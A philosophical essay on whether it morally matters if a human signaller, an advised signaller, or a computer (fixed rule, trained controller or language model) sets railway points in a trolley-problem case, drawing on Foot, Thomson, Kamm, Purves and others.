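# Human or Computer at the Railway Points: Does It Matter Who Makes a Life-and-Death Switching Decision?

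## The railway points case and three ways of deciding it

The railway points case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway train is heading for five people on the main track. Before it reaches them, it will cross a set of points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another (North Americans call them a switch). Setting the points for the side track would save the five, but the train would then kill one person working there. The case is one of a family of puzzles that philosophers call the trolley problem, after the American word for a tram. Most of the writing on it is about what a person at the points is morally permitted to do. A newer question is whether anything changes when a computer sets the points, or when a person sets them on a computer's advice.

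The train's brakes have failed, and it will certainly kill everyone on the track it takes and no one on the other. There is no third option, because nobody can give a warning in time, derail the train or climb clear. Nobody is at fault for the runaway train or for being on the track. The six people are strangers, and nothing about them makes one life count for more than another.

### Where the case came from

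Versions of the railway points case are older than its name. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a moral questionnaire in which a railway switchman controls the points and the one person who would die is his own child. In 1951 the German legal scholar Hans Welzel imagined a freight train heading for a full, stationary passenger train. A switchman diverts the freight train into a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. Welzel was interested in how the criminal law should treat the switchman.

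The version of the case that started the modern debate comes from an article on abortion by Philippa Foot, then a philosopher at Oxford. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, notes that it appeared in the year the United Kingdom legalised abortion. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man. Both would be trading one life for five, yet she wrote that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most people would be appalled at what the judge is considering. She took the verdict on the driver as obvious and was puzzled by the difference between the two cases.

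Foot also stipulated that anyone on the track the tram enters will die, though she knew this was artificial. In a real tunnel, the man might cling to the wall and survive. She excluded such chances because she wanted to compare aiming at a death with merely foreseeing one, and different odds of survival would have complicated the comparison. The stipulation is just as useful when a computer makes the decision, because it removes any advantage the computer might have in estimating who would survive. That advantage would come from accuracy, and an equally accurate person would have it too.

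The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in a 1976 article. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) kept Foot's driver and added a case called Bystander at the Switch. In this case the driver sees the five, brakes to no effect and faints, but a passer-by can throw the switch. Thomson thought the passer-by may do so, though she later changed her mind. She contrasted this with a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Everyone she asked thought that pushing him would be wrong.

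Thomson's verdict on the bystander holds only if other things are equal. If the five were Mafia members dressed as workmen who had tied the one workman to the other track, hoping somebody would turn the trolley onto him, turning it would be a mistake. A bystander who can't rule out such things takes what she called a moral risk. The points case excludes that risk by stipulation.

In Thomson's cases, the trolley company has charged the driver with the safety of everyone the trolley might harm, whereas the bystander is a private person who happens to be there. The switchmen in Sharp's and Welzel's cases don't quite match either, because they are railway employees in charge of the points but aren't driving a train.

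The computer entered the case in 2006, when Allen, Wallach and Smit opened *Why Machine Ethics?* with Foot's driver, asked readers what they would do, and then asked what a computer or robot would do. They asked because driverless trains were already common at airports and were beginning to appear in the London Underground and the Paris and Copenhagen metros. They called these trains "ethically oblivious", but expected dilemmas of roughly this kind to become more likely as rail networks grew more complex. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen then wrote a book on the subject, *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in late 2008. In a 2009 magazine article, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach replaced the driver with a signalman standing at the switch, and asked what a computer that could switch the train *should* do, rather than what it would do.

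In March 2009 a team around the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson began an internet survey in which an autonomous train made the decision. Respondents chose Yes, Neutral or No and had to write a reason or adopt someone else's. Danielson (2015) reports that many of them rejected the set-up. Some wrote that the robot should stop the train. One respondent wrote that any competent engineer would have built the system to stop in an emergency, and that managers who had overridden this belonged in jail. Others thought that the people on the track had been foolish to walk there. These replies may be sensible about railways, but they don't address the dilemma, so the case has to state explicitly that the brakes have failed, that there is no third option and that the workers are not to blame.

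### One signal box, three arrangements

In the railway points case, a signal box stands at the foot of a long slope. An empty freight train with nobody aboard has broken away at the top because of a fault that no inspection would have caught. Five workers are repairing the main track in a cutting too steep to climb out of. A sixth, the side-track worker, is in a similar cutting on the side track. All six are in the places assigned in their work orders. The points are set for the main track, and there are twenty seconds left to decide whether to switch them.

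In the first arrangement, an unaided human makes the decision. A signaller looks out of the window, sees the train and both cuttings, and either diverts the train by pulling a lever that sets the points for the side track or leaves the points as they are.

In the advised human case, the signal box has a computer that uses cameras on the line to work out where the train will go and whom it will hit. The signaller's screen shows a recommendation to divert the train. The signaller can follow or ignore it, and the points move only if the signaller pulls the lever.

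The automatic decision uses the same cameras and program, but the program's output goes to a motor that moves the points. The signaller is at lunch, or the railway no longer staffs the signal box. The computer selects the track and sets the points, and no human acts between the time the train breaks away and the time it reaches the junction.

The arrangement in which a computer advises the signaller may differ physically from the automatic one by only a cable and a motor. If the unaided signaller would have diverted the train, and the advised signaller follows the computer's recommendation, the train takes the same track in all three arrangements and the same person dies. So if it matters who sets the points, the reason must be something other than the number of deaths in this accident.

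Real railways don't always fit these three categories. Allen and colleagues described trains on London's Central line that computers drove through the stations while a human driver stayed in the cab. A person who watches a computer and can override it falls somewhere between the advised human and the automatic decision. If that person has a minute to intervene, letting the computer's choice stand seems to be their own decision, but it probably isn't if they have only two seconds.

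Two parties outside the signal box also affect what happens there. The first is the designer, who builds, trains or programs the computer and so decides beforehand how it will respond. "The designer" may be many people. Allen and colleagues point out that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and that perhaps no single person or group can fully grasp how its parts will behave together in a new situation. The second is the operator, here the railway company, which chose how the switching decision would be made. An unaided signaller also has an operator, which hired and trained the signaller and wrote the rule book, but has no designer.

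The people on the tracks have no say in the decision. The five will die if the points stay as they are. The side-track worker is in no danger from the train unless a person or a computer diverts it.

### Four questions in one

A person who asks whether it matters who sets the points could have any of these in mind:

- Is it permissible to divert the train?
- Which choice is right, diverting the train or leaving the points?
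- Who is responsible for what follows?
- Is the arrangement itself acceptable, whatever comes of it on the day?

An act is permissible if it is not wrong to do it, and required if it would be wrong not to do it. Every required act is permissible, but many permissible acts are optional. Foot wrote that the driver *must* steer for the track with one man on it, whereas Thomson claimed only that the bystander *may* throw the switch. Thomson also reported that everyone she had asked about the driver thought he may turn the trolley, but only some thought he must.

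This difference separates the first two questions. Suppose that diverting is permissible but not required. Then a signaller does nothing wrong whether or not she pulls the lever. Two people could accept this, and so both answer yes to the question about permission, but disagree about whether diverting is the right choice, because one thinks that the reasons favour it and the other thinks that they favour neither option.

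"Responsible" can mean at least three things. Someone is to blame if they are at fault for a wrong or unjustified choice. They are answerable if they can rightly be asked to explain and justify a choice, whether or not it was wrong. They are liable if they owe compensation or a legal penalty, which can happen without any fault.

Suppose the unaided signaller diverts the train and is right to do so. She is still answerable, because an inquiry may ask why she pulled the lever and she owes it an explanation. If her explanation is good, nobody has grounds to blame her. The railway company may still have to compensate the side-track worker's family, in which case it is liable even though neither it nor the signaller did anything wrong.

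Even a signaller who chose well may have something to make amends for. Thomson suggested that a bystander who throws the switch does the one worker "a wrong it was morally permissible to do him". The bystander sacrifices the worker's life for the five without the worker's consent. On this view, an act can be permissible and still leave one particular person with a complaint.

Whether the arrangement was acceptable is also a separate question from the other three. Suppose the computer in the signal box picks a track at random and the designer has hidden this from the railway company. On the day of the accident, it picks the side track. If diverting was right, the points ended up where they should have been, and no more people died than would have died with a conscientious signaller on duty. The arrangement was still indefensible, and the designer is to blame for it. Now suppose instead that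 a railway trains its signallers well and staffs its boxes properly, but a signaller freezes and leaves the points alone. If diverting was required, she did the wrong thing, though she perhaps deserves little blame because she had only twenty seconds to act. Her lapse alone wouldn't make it unacceptable to put trained people in signal boxes.

Whether people accept a practice is also a different question from whether it is morally acceptable. The London Underground first tested driverless trains in April 1964. Engineers maintained that such trains were safer than trains with human drivers, but, as Allen and colleagues recount, rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers weren't entirely convinced, so human drivers kept the task of taking trains through stations. This resistance shows what people were willing to accept, but whether they had good reason to resist is a moral question.

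Experiments on cases like this use two more labels, "utilitarian" and "deontological". Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare taken together. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better consequences overall. Psychologists call sacrificing one person to save more the utilitarian choice (some write "consequentialist") and refusing to do so the deontological choice. Some also explain the choices by different mental processes. Barqué-Duran, in *Does Humanity Want Computers Making Moral Decisions?*, summarises the usual explanation, that deontological judgments are mostly quick and emotional and consequentialist judgments come from controlled reflection.

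The labels describe what people choose but are a poor guide to why. One respondent quoted by Danielson refused to divert the autonomous train because the five "deserved to die for walking on the track", a reason based on punishment that has little to do with protecting the one person from being sacrificed. In a companion survey with a human bystander at the switch, people voted to divert because they thought a single person could be warned in time with a shout, so they weren't agreeing to sacrifice anybody. Thomson herself held that rights take precedence over gains in total welfare, but she still thought that the bystander may throw the switch. If she had thrown it in an experiment that recorded only her choice, she would have been classified as a utilitarian.

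## Whether a computer that sets the points has made a decision

A signaller who diverts the train does so for a reason, whether or not anyone records it. She may have thought that five deaths are worse than one. When a computer diverts the train, there is also a reason why the points moved, but only in the sense of a cause, which an engineer could trace back through the motor and the program to the cameras. Tracing that cause doesn't settle whether anything in the signal box took the five lives to be a reason for moving the points.

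A device selects an output if it has several possible outputs and something about its input or inner state fixes which one it produces, so even a thermostat selects. Something decides for a reason only if it takes a consideration to count in favour of an option and chooses the option because of it. Barqué-Duran writes that computers that select among courses of action engage in "a kind of" decision-making, and that the values engineers build in largely determine its ethical side. How much of the decision is left to the computer depends on which computer sets the points.

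### Three machines for one signal box

The simplest machine follows a fixed rule and sends the train to the track where its cameras detect fewer people. If the cameras detect five people on the main track and one on the side track, the program compares the numbers and the motor sets the points for the side track. The machine selects the track during the twenty seconds of the emergency, but it only has to count people and apply the rule. The designer chose that rule, perhaps years earlier, and the railway company accepted it when it installed the machine. The designer also determined what happens when the numbers are equal, either by writing an instruction for that case or by forgetting to include one.

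A trained controller has no such line in its program. The designer collects several thousand scenes of trains approaching junctions, and people label each scene with the track they think the train should take. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the controller until its outputs match the labels. This controller also selects a track within the twenty seconds, but it is harder to say who determined which one. The labellers judged other scenes, the designer chose the scenes and the procedure, and perhaps none of them ever considered a choice between five people and one in a pair of cuttings. The controller may also have learned something nobody intended. If every worker in the training scenes wore an orange jacket, it might be steering trains away from orange rather than from people, though it would still save the five on the day of the accident.

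The philosopher List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compared explicit constraints with training on examples as ways of getting a machine to behave morally. Explicit constraints may make it easier to check in advance that the machine will comply, but moral norms are extremely hard to write as code. Training on examples may come closer to human judgment, but the result is harder to verify.

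The third machine is a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more text. It receives a written description of what the cameras show, with an instruction to choose a track and explain the choice. It prints "divert", followed by an explanation that five deaths are worse than one and that nobody on either track has a special claim to rescue. Other software reads the word "divert" and starts the motor. The model selects a string of words, and it does so during the emergency. If its settings allow some randomness, the same description could produce a different answer on another day. The people who wrote the training text, the company that trained the model and the engineer who wrote the instruction all influenced the answer, but none of them settled it the way the person who wrote the fixed rule did.

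The language model's explanation doesn't show that it decided for a reason. In the order just described, the motor can start before the explanation exists, so the explanation can't have caused the choice. Asking for the explanation first helps somewhat, because the words a model has already printed affect the words that follow, but an engineer would still have to check that the stated reason affects the choice. If the model also prints "divert" when there are five people on the side track and one on the main track, or changes its answer when the description merely lists the tracks in a different order, then concern for the larger number didn't determine its choice. People can be wrong about their own reasons too, so a signaller might also fail such a check. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor hopes for robots that will act *from* ethical principles as well as according to them, but a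 printed explanation by itself is evidence only that the output accords with a principle.

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an Oxford essay, distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones. The governing body of a sport makes an original decision when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative decisions when he applies them. She would allow computers to make derivative decisions but not original ones. By that standard the fixed-rule machine is acceptable, since it only applies its designer's rules. A language model told only to do what is right comes closest to making an original decision. The trained controller falls somewhere between them, and Alrawashdeh admits that the distinction is often blurry.

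### How little it takes to be an agent

Some philosophers define agency so that fairly simple machines can have it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed that an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. The fixed-rule machine responds to its cameras, and it might test itself every night without prompting, but it can't change its own rule, so it isn't an agent by this definition. A controller that keeps learning after installation could count as one to a railway inspector who sees only that its behaviour changes from month to month, though an engineer who can see the unchanging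 program that does the learning might disagree.

Their test of good and evil is similarly undemanding. An observer sets a threshold on what the machine observably does, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that the machine never sends a train towards the larger group, the learning controller is a good agent until it kills five people to spare one. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate moral agency from mental states, free will and responsibility. A reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), used the same levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents. It also raised the question of whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

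List requires more, defining an intentional agent as a system that has states representing how things are, states encoding its goals, and a capacity to act on those representations in pursuit of those goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that the three conditions hold. It isn't obvious that the fixed-rule machine meets them. It represents the number of people on each track, but calling its comparison of two numbers a goal seems generous. List says that an automated train in a tunnel raises no new kind of risk because its surroundings are so restricted, and he suggests that some such systems are best viewed as advanced tools. The surroundings of a signal box are nearly as restricted, although lives depend on the outcome.

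An intentional agent may still not be a moral agent. List says a moral agent must also be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. Animals lack this capacity, but he argues that a well-organised company can have it, because people can challenge its conduct on moral grounds and get a justification in return. He sees no barrier in principle to an electronic system with the same capacity, though he didn't claim in 2021 that one existed. A language model at least appears to have it, since a railway manager could object to its choice and receive a defence or a retraction. Whether this is moral judgment or a fluent imitation of it is disputed. List proposes that regulators require autonomous machines in high-stakes settings either to be moral agents or to have legal representatives who take over the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence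 and Liability*, a published comment on his article, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a machine's quality.

Johnson (2006) argued in *Computer systems* that computers are not moral agents and won't become so by getting more sophisticated. On the traditional account of action, she wrote, there must be an agent whose inner mental state includes an intention to act. That state must cause an outward movement, which must have an effect on someone it can help or harm. Changes inside the computer in the signal box start the motor, the points move, and the side-track worker dies, so the computer meets every condition except the one about mental states.

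Johnson added that even if a computer's inner states are called mental, none of them is an intending to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes her explanation that intending accounts for how two agents with the same desires and beliefs may behave differently. Two signallers might both believe that diverting the train will save four lives on balance, and both want to save them, yet only one pulls the lever. Two copies of the fixed-rule program with the same camera feed will do the same thing. Copies of a language model might act differently, but only because of a random number, which is hardly freedom in Johnson's sense.

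Johnson still distinguished computers from natural events such as landslides. Because people make and install computers on purpose, she called them moral entities and wanted moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together. Her disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is partly over the meaning of "moral agent", since they don't require the mental states that she says computers lack. The more important disagreement is over whether a machine could ever treat the five lives as a reason to act, and a well-known argument about weapons depends on the answer.

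### The right-reasons argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raised two objections to autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human decision at that moment. One objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for a computer to follow, so the weapons will make moral mistakes. That has no force in the points case, where the computer sends the train down the same track as a conscientious signaller. The other objection is supposed to hold even for a machine that never makes a mistake. Applied to the points, it goes like this:

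1. Whoever decides which people will die ought to decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires taking it as a reason, which involves some attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine that selects which people will die does not do so for the right reasons.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine make the selection.

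To support the demand for right reasons, Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers. One is a racist who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, but kills only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who fights by the same rules although moral considerations mean nothing to him. Many people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly deployed either man, even if both acted only as a good soldier would. On this argument, a machine is like the sociopath.

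Purves and colleagues don't argue for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons, and they accept that their objection could be outweighed if such weapons were morally much better than human soldiers. They also accept an awkward consequence about landmines. Because the objection applies only to weapons that choose their victims, it applies to a smart mine that spares civilians but not to an ordinary mine, even though the smart mine is better in that respect. They reply that sparing civilians must also be weighed. Similarly, on the railway, the objection applies to a computer that checks where people are before setting the points, but not to points that a company has fixed so that every runaway train goes down the side track, however many people are there.

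The claim that machines lack the relevant attitudes is also harder to apply now. Purves and colleagues had in mind narrow systems that couldn't pass for human in conversation. That description fits the fixed-rule machine and the trained controller, but a language model needs a separate argument. It can discuss the considerations at length, and someone who thinks attitudes consist in how a system processes and uses information may credit it with some. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a robot would have to be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly to be useful in war. But that response could be another trained output, so it wouldn't show that the robot takes anything as a reason.

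### Hatred and a falling rock

According to the argument, lacking good reasons is a moral defect, much like having bad ones. Two variations on the points case illustrate the difference. In one, the signaller hates the side-track worker and pulls the lever to kill him, with no thought for the five. In the other, nobody is in the signal box, and a falling rock hits the mechanism and moves the points. In both cases, the train takes the side track and kills the same person.

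Purves and colleagues defend the view that acting rightly requires the right intention. If so, the hateful signaller acts wrongly when he diverts the train. But suppose a coworker beside him has just enough time to grab his arm. If a signaller with better motives may divert the train, it would be bizarre for the coworker to stop him because of his motives, since the five people he was about to save would die.

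Thomson made the general point in a later article, *Self-Defense* (1991). A pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He needs to look at the factory and the hospital to find the answer. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's reasons rarely determine whether an act is permissible, though they do affect what the act means to other people and how much they may blame the agent. On this view, the side-track worker's family can hold something against the hateful signaller that they couldn't hold against a conscientious one, even though both acted permissibly.

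Scanlon allowed that reasons can also matter indirectly, because they help predict what a person will do. The hateful signaller would presumably have left the points alone if his enemy had been one of the five. That is a strong reason to take him off the job, and it may explain much of the unease about the racist soldier. This concern about predictability doesn't count against a machine whose behaviour the railway has tested and understands.

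Some philosophers think that intentions affect permissibility. According to the doctrine of double effect, which Foot examined in a 1967 article, it can be wrong to aim at a death even when it would be permissible to cause that death as a foreseen side effect. By this doctrine, the hateful signaller, who aims at the worker's death, might act wrongly, but a computer with no attitudes would not, because it doesn't aim at anything. To object to the computer, Purves and colleagues need the stronger principle that taking a life is wrong unless the one who takes it acts for a good reason.

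The falling rock has no reasons either, yet nobody would say that it did something impermissible. The natural reply is that a rock doesn't act, whereas the machine chooses whom to kill. But then the machine must be enough of an agent to choose and too little of one to have reasons, and it's hard to see why that would be worse than having no agency at all. Purves and colleagues concede that asking what a driverless car should do can sound like asking what an avalanche should do. They say it may be more precise to ask what the programmers should have designed the car to do, which shifts attention to the people who put the machine there.

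### Harmed but not wronged

Alrawashdeh reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the victim. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in tying blame to attitudes such as resentment, which make sense only towards certain kinds of agent. It can be appropriate for her to resent a person who punches her, but not a cat that bites her. Only an agent that grasps moral reasons can wrong anyone, she argues, and a computer that has never felt pain or feared death can't grasp why killing is bad. A computer's victim is therefore harmed but not wronged. Accusing the computer of wronging someone would be almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating a person's right to life. She thinks this is a real loss, because confronting a wrongdoer face to face can help a victim, and public recognition of a wrong can lead people to start repairing it.

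This seems right about the falling rock. The side-track worker would be the victim of an accident, and his family would have nobody to resent for the way the points moved. But suppose the railway company had rigged the rock to fall on the points whenever a runaway train was heading for the larger group. Then the company might have wronged the worker, even though the rock hadn't. The fixed-rule machine is like the rigged rock, so someone may have wronged the worker even though the machine didn't.

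Putting a computer in charge may not take any complaint away from the one worker. If Thomson was right that a bystander who permissibly diverts the trolley still wrongs him, then he has a complaint against the conscientious signaller, and in the automatic case he has much the same complaint against the people who installed the rule. If permissible diverting wrongs nobody, the conscientious signaller hasn't wronged him, so he has no complaint to lose. The hateful signaller is different because he is glad of the worker's death, but few people would want a human at the points just so that the worker could resent someone like that.

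Alrawashdeh would probably accept much of this for the fixed rule. She compares such cases to a nurse who follows the guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman then has a heart attack. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible. Her worry applies more strongly to the controller that steers trains away from orange jackets. Nobody decided that orange should matter, so if the controller kills someone whom a sound rule would have spared, there may be no original decision to complain about. This is one way that what philosophers call a responsibility gap can arise.

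### The reasons behind the machine

The same argument offers an answer to Purves and colleagues. Perhaps the computer has no reasons, but the designer wrote the rule because it would save more lives, and that is surely a right reason. The human reasoning took place earlier, when the rule was written. This fits Johnson's view that the intentions of designers and users play a part whenever a machine is involved in human action.

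The answer works best for the fixed rule, whose effect at the points is exactly what its author had in mind. It is weaker for the trained controller. The designer may have wanted to save as many people as possible, but if the controller responds to jackets, that aim explains why the controller exists and is connected to what happened at the points only by luck. With the language model, the link depends on whether concern for the larger number drives the output. In general, List doubts that a designer's part in a machine's history makes the machine's conduct the designer's own, and compares designers to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison seems far-fetched for a program that can only leave the points or move them.

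The people who installed the computer may also have had the wrong reasons. A railway company might automate its signal box to save a signaller's wages and never think about runaway trains. If an action were right only when done for the right reasons, the company's motive would count against every rescue the computer made. More plausibly, the company deserves no credit for saving the five, but the points should still move.

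The right-reasons argument still supports a smaller complaint about the arrangement. A signaller considers these six people before one of them dies, but with the fixed-rule machine, somebody once considered people in general and nobody considers the man on the side track. He might reasonably mind that. It is hard to say how much this should count, and Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. If the computer is no more accurate than the signaller, as the points case assumes, this could be a reason to keep a person in the signal box, but it isn't a reason to leave the train heading for the five when only the computer is there to divert it.

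## Whether permission to divert depends on who diverts

Even if a conscientious signaller is permitted to divert the train, a passer-by who has wandered into the signal box might not be, and the same might be true of a computer. Whether the permission extends to them depends on what kind of reasons there are for and against diverting.

Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anybody who can act on it. One such reason for diverting the train is that it would save four lives on balance. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it. In Sharp's 1905 questionnaire, the one person who would die was the switchman's own child, so he had a reason to leave the points alone that a stranger at the same lever would not have had. Buckland's *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* describes an indexical relation, roughly a "my" or an "I" that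 ties the agent to what the reason is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, philosophers have drawn the distinction in three main ways that are incompatible, but the rough version is enough for this case.

Consequentialists think that only results make an act right or wrong. As *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons* explains, their theories can settle what is permissible without referring to the agent or the agent's place in the world. If the signaller should divert the train, the passer-by and the computer should too. Who decides can still matter, but only because it changes the results. A less accurate decider would save fewer people, but in the points case the computer and the signaller are equally accurate, so only side effects could make a difference. A signaller who kills a colleague may sleep badly for years, and passengers may stop trusting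 a railway when they hear that a program chose who died. A consequentialist counts these effects too, but they would have to be large to outweigh four lives.

Other philosophers accept a constraint on killing. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, a lecture that became part of her book *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, Frances Kamm (2013) illustrates it with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Killing him seems plainly wrong. A side constraint, as Kamm uses the term, takes priority over the greater good rather than being just one factor to weigh against it. It is also agent-relative, because it requires each person not to kill rather than to minimize the number of killings. It therefore forbids committing one murder even to prevent two murders by somebody else. For anyone who accepts such a constraint, it can matter how the person at the points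 is related to each death.

### Killing five or letting five die

Foot explained her verdict on the tram driver by distinguishing negative duties (not to harm people) from positive duties (to help them). When the two conflict, the negative duty normally takes precedence. The surgeon has to choose between killing one person and failing to help five, so he may not kill. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as he can.

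Thomson argued that the driver would be killing the five even if he merely let the tram run on. She compared him with a motorist whose brakes fail when there are five people in the road ahead. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, he can't plausibly say that he only let them die.

A bystander at the switch did not set the trolley moving. He kills one person if he throws the switch and lets five die if he doesn't, the same choice the surgeon faces. Foot's rule therefore forbids throwing it. In 1985, Thomson was confident that the bystander may throw the switch, and treated the case as a problem for Foot's explanation. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she concluded that Foot's explanation was right and that the bystander must not throw the switch.

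Her argument begins with a bystander who has three options. He can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley to the right, where it will kill a workman, or turn it to the left, where he is standing himself. Kamm and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, set out the reasoning in much the same way:

1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay what it costs, may do it only if he pays the cost himself. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
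2. Morality doesn't require him to give his life for the five, so he may let them die.
3. Now remove the track on which he is standing, so that he can only turn the trolley onto the workman or do nothing. Perhaps he would not have turned it onto himself if he could. Then he can't decently think himself entitled to make the workman pay.
4. Perhaps he would have turned it onto himself. Even so, the workman hasn't agreed to make the same sacrifice and doesn't have to.
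5. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman.

Thomson's driver is in a different position because he would be killing five people unjustly if he did nothing. Thomson held that he may, and indeed must, turn the trolley onto the one person, even if he would never have turned it onto himself. If she was right, permission to divert depends on who diverts.

### Objections to Thomson's later view

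Shaver mainly objects to inferring what the bystander may do from what he can decently think. Suppose a man would refuse to suffer even a blackened toenail to save five lives. Perhaps he can't decently think himself entitled to blacken someone else's toenail to save them, but he still ought to do it, because five lives matter more than a toenail. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft may be a poor person to introduce one, but whether he may do so depends on the reasons for and against a draft. The bystander's unwillingness to die would be evidence about his character, but it doesn't change what the five or the workman stand to lose.

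Kamm distinguishes imposing a cost on people from demanding that they volunteer to bear it. She thinks that someone may put a shield around the five knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill another person, even though he wouldn't put it there if the trolley would bounce towards him. The person killed hasn't consented either, so the example also counts against the step about consent. Kamm does require some impartiality, in that a bystander who may impose the loss on the workman has to accept that somebody else could permissibly impose it on him. She adds that the workman may fight back, even by sending the trolley back if he can, so a permissible diversion doesn't oblige him to accept his death. The argument depends heavily on the shield example, and someone persuaded by Thomson may decide that putting up the shield is wrong too.

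Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser asked people about the three-way choice. Di Nucci's *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* reports that most thought they should either kill the one or sacrifice themselves, which Huebner and Hauser took as evidence against Thomson. But Thomson argued that the three-way choice should change people's minds about the ordinary choice, and a poll on the three-way choice alone doesn't test that.

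According to Shaver, William FitzPatrick objected in 2009 that other cases in which it is wrong to make someone else bear a loss don't settle what to do when the death is a side effect of diverting a threat. Shaver thinks Thomson could answer that she relied only on readers' agreement about the trolley case itself. In a later chapter, *Shunted trolleys and other diversions* (2023), FitzPatrick argues that the bystander may divert after all and that Foot's theory needs only minor revisions. Hallvard Lillehammer's introduction to the volume describes FitzPatrick's solution as an account of reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces. Presumably the idea is that anyone who uses streets and railways might end up in the path of a runaway vehicle, so they could all reasonably accept a norm of steering it towards fewer people. Such a norm needn't depend on who does the steering.

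The most damaging objection concerns the driver. Kamm imagines that he can't steer away from the five but can press a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body would stop it. If a driver may kill one person whenever he would otherwise kill five, he may press the button, yet that seems as wrong as cutting up the healthy patient. So the fact that he would otherwise kill five can't be enough to permit him to kill one. Kamm also imagines that the driver has been thrown from the trolley and landed beside a switch. He must now either kill one or let five die, but she thinks he may still divert the trolley. She concludes that permission usually depends on how the killing comes about, and that if the driver may turn the trolley, a bystander may too.

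Kamm allows exceptions. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can turn it either towards one person or towards his own life-support machine, which is keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks he should turn it towards the machine, because the five have no claim on him to keep it running. They might have a different complaint if somebody else cut them off. In the points case, though, the five workers have the same claim not to be hit by the train whoever is in the signal box.

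Even if everyone has the same permission to divert, some people may also have a duty to. Kamm suggests that a driver who would otherwise kill the five might have this duty, whereas a bystander would only be permitted to divert. Helen Frowe argues that the bystander has the duty too, because people must protect others from harm when they can do so without infringing anyone's rights or sacrificing too much themselves. Peter Graham, in a chapter that Lillehammer summarises, finds that premise implausible and thinks that the bystander may leave the switch alone.

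### The computer as driver, signaller or passer-by

Foot, Thomson and Kamm made these arguments about people, so applying them to a computer involves some guesswork. If the computer isn't a moral agent, it can't literally have permission to do anything, and the question becomes whether people may have it divert the train.

A computer that drives the train seems to be in the position of Foot's driver. If it controls the steering and holds its course, it runs the five down just as the motorist does when he lets go of the wheel. Foot's rule and Thomson's later argument both imply that it should take the track with one person on it. But the computer in the signal box controls only the points, and the freight train broke away by itself.

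A signaller is not quite like Thomson's driver or her bystander. The driver differs from the bystander because the company has charged him with people's safety and because he would be killing the five if he did nothing. The signaller shares the responsibility for safety, but she isn't driving the train. Kamm considers a bystander who had promised to save the five and so would do them some injustice by leaving them to die. She supposes that Thomson would still forbid him to divert the trolley, since killing someone is a worse injustice than breaking a promise. If a signaller's contract is like a promise, then on Thomson's later view neither she nor a computer that does her job may divert the train.

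This result can be avoided. The runaway train belongs to the railway company, and if it runs down five people, the company in some sense kills them. The signaller acts on the company's behalf, and the computer is part of the equipment with which the company controls its trains, so perhaps both inherit the driver's position from the company. If a railway enthusiast secretly wired his own computer to the points, that computer would be more like a passer-by, even if it ran exactly the same program. On this view, the computer's position depends on who put it there and with what authority, and its being a computer makes no difference.

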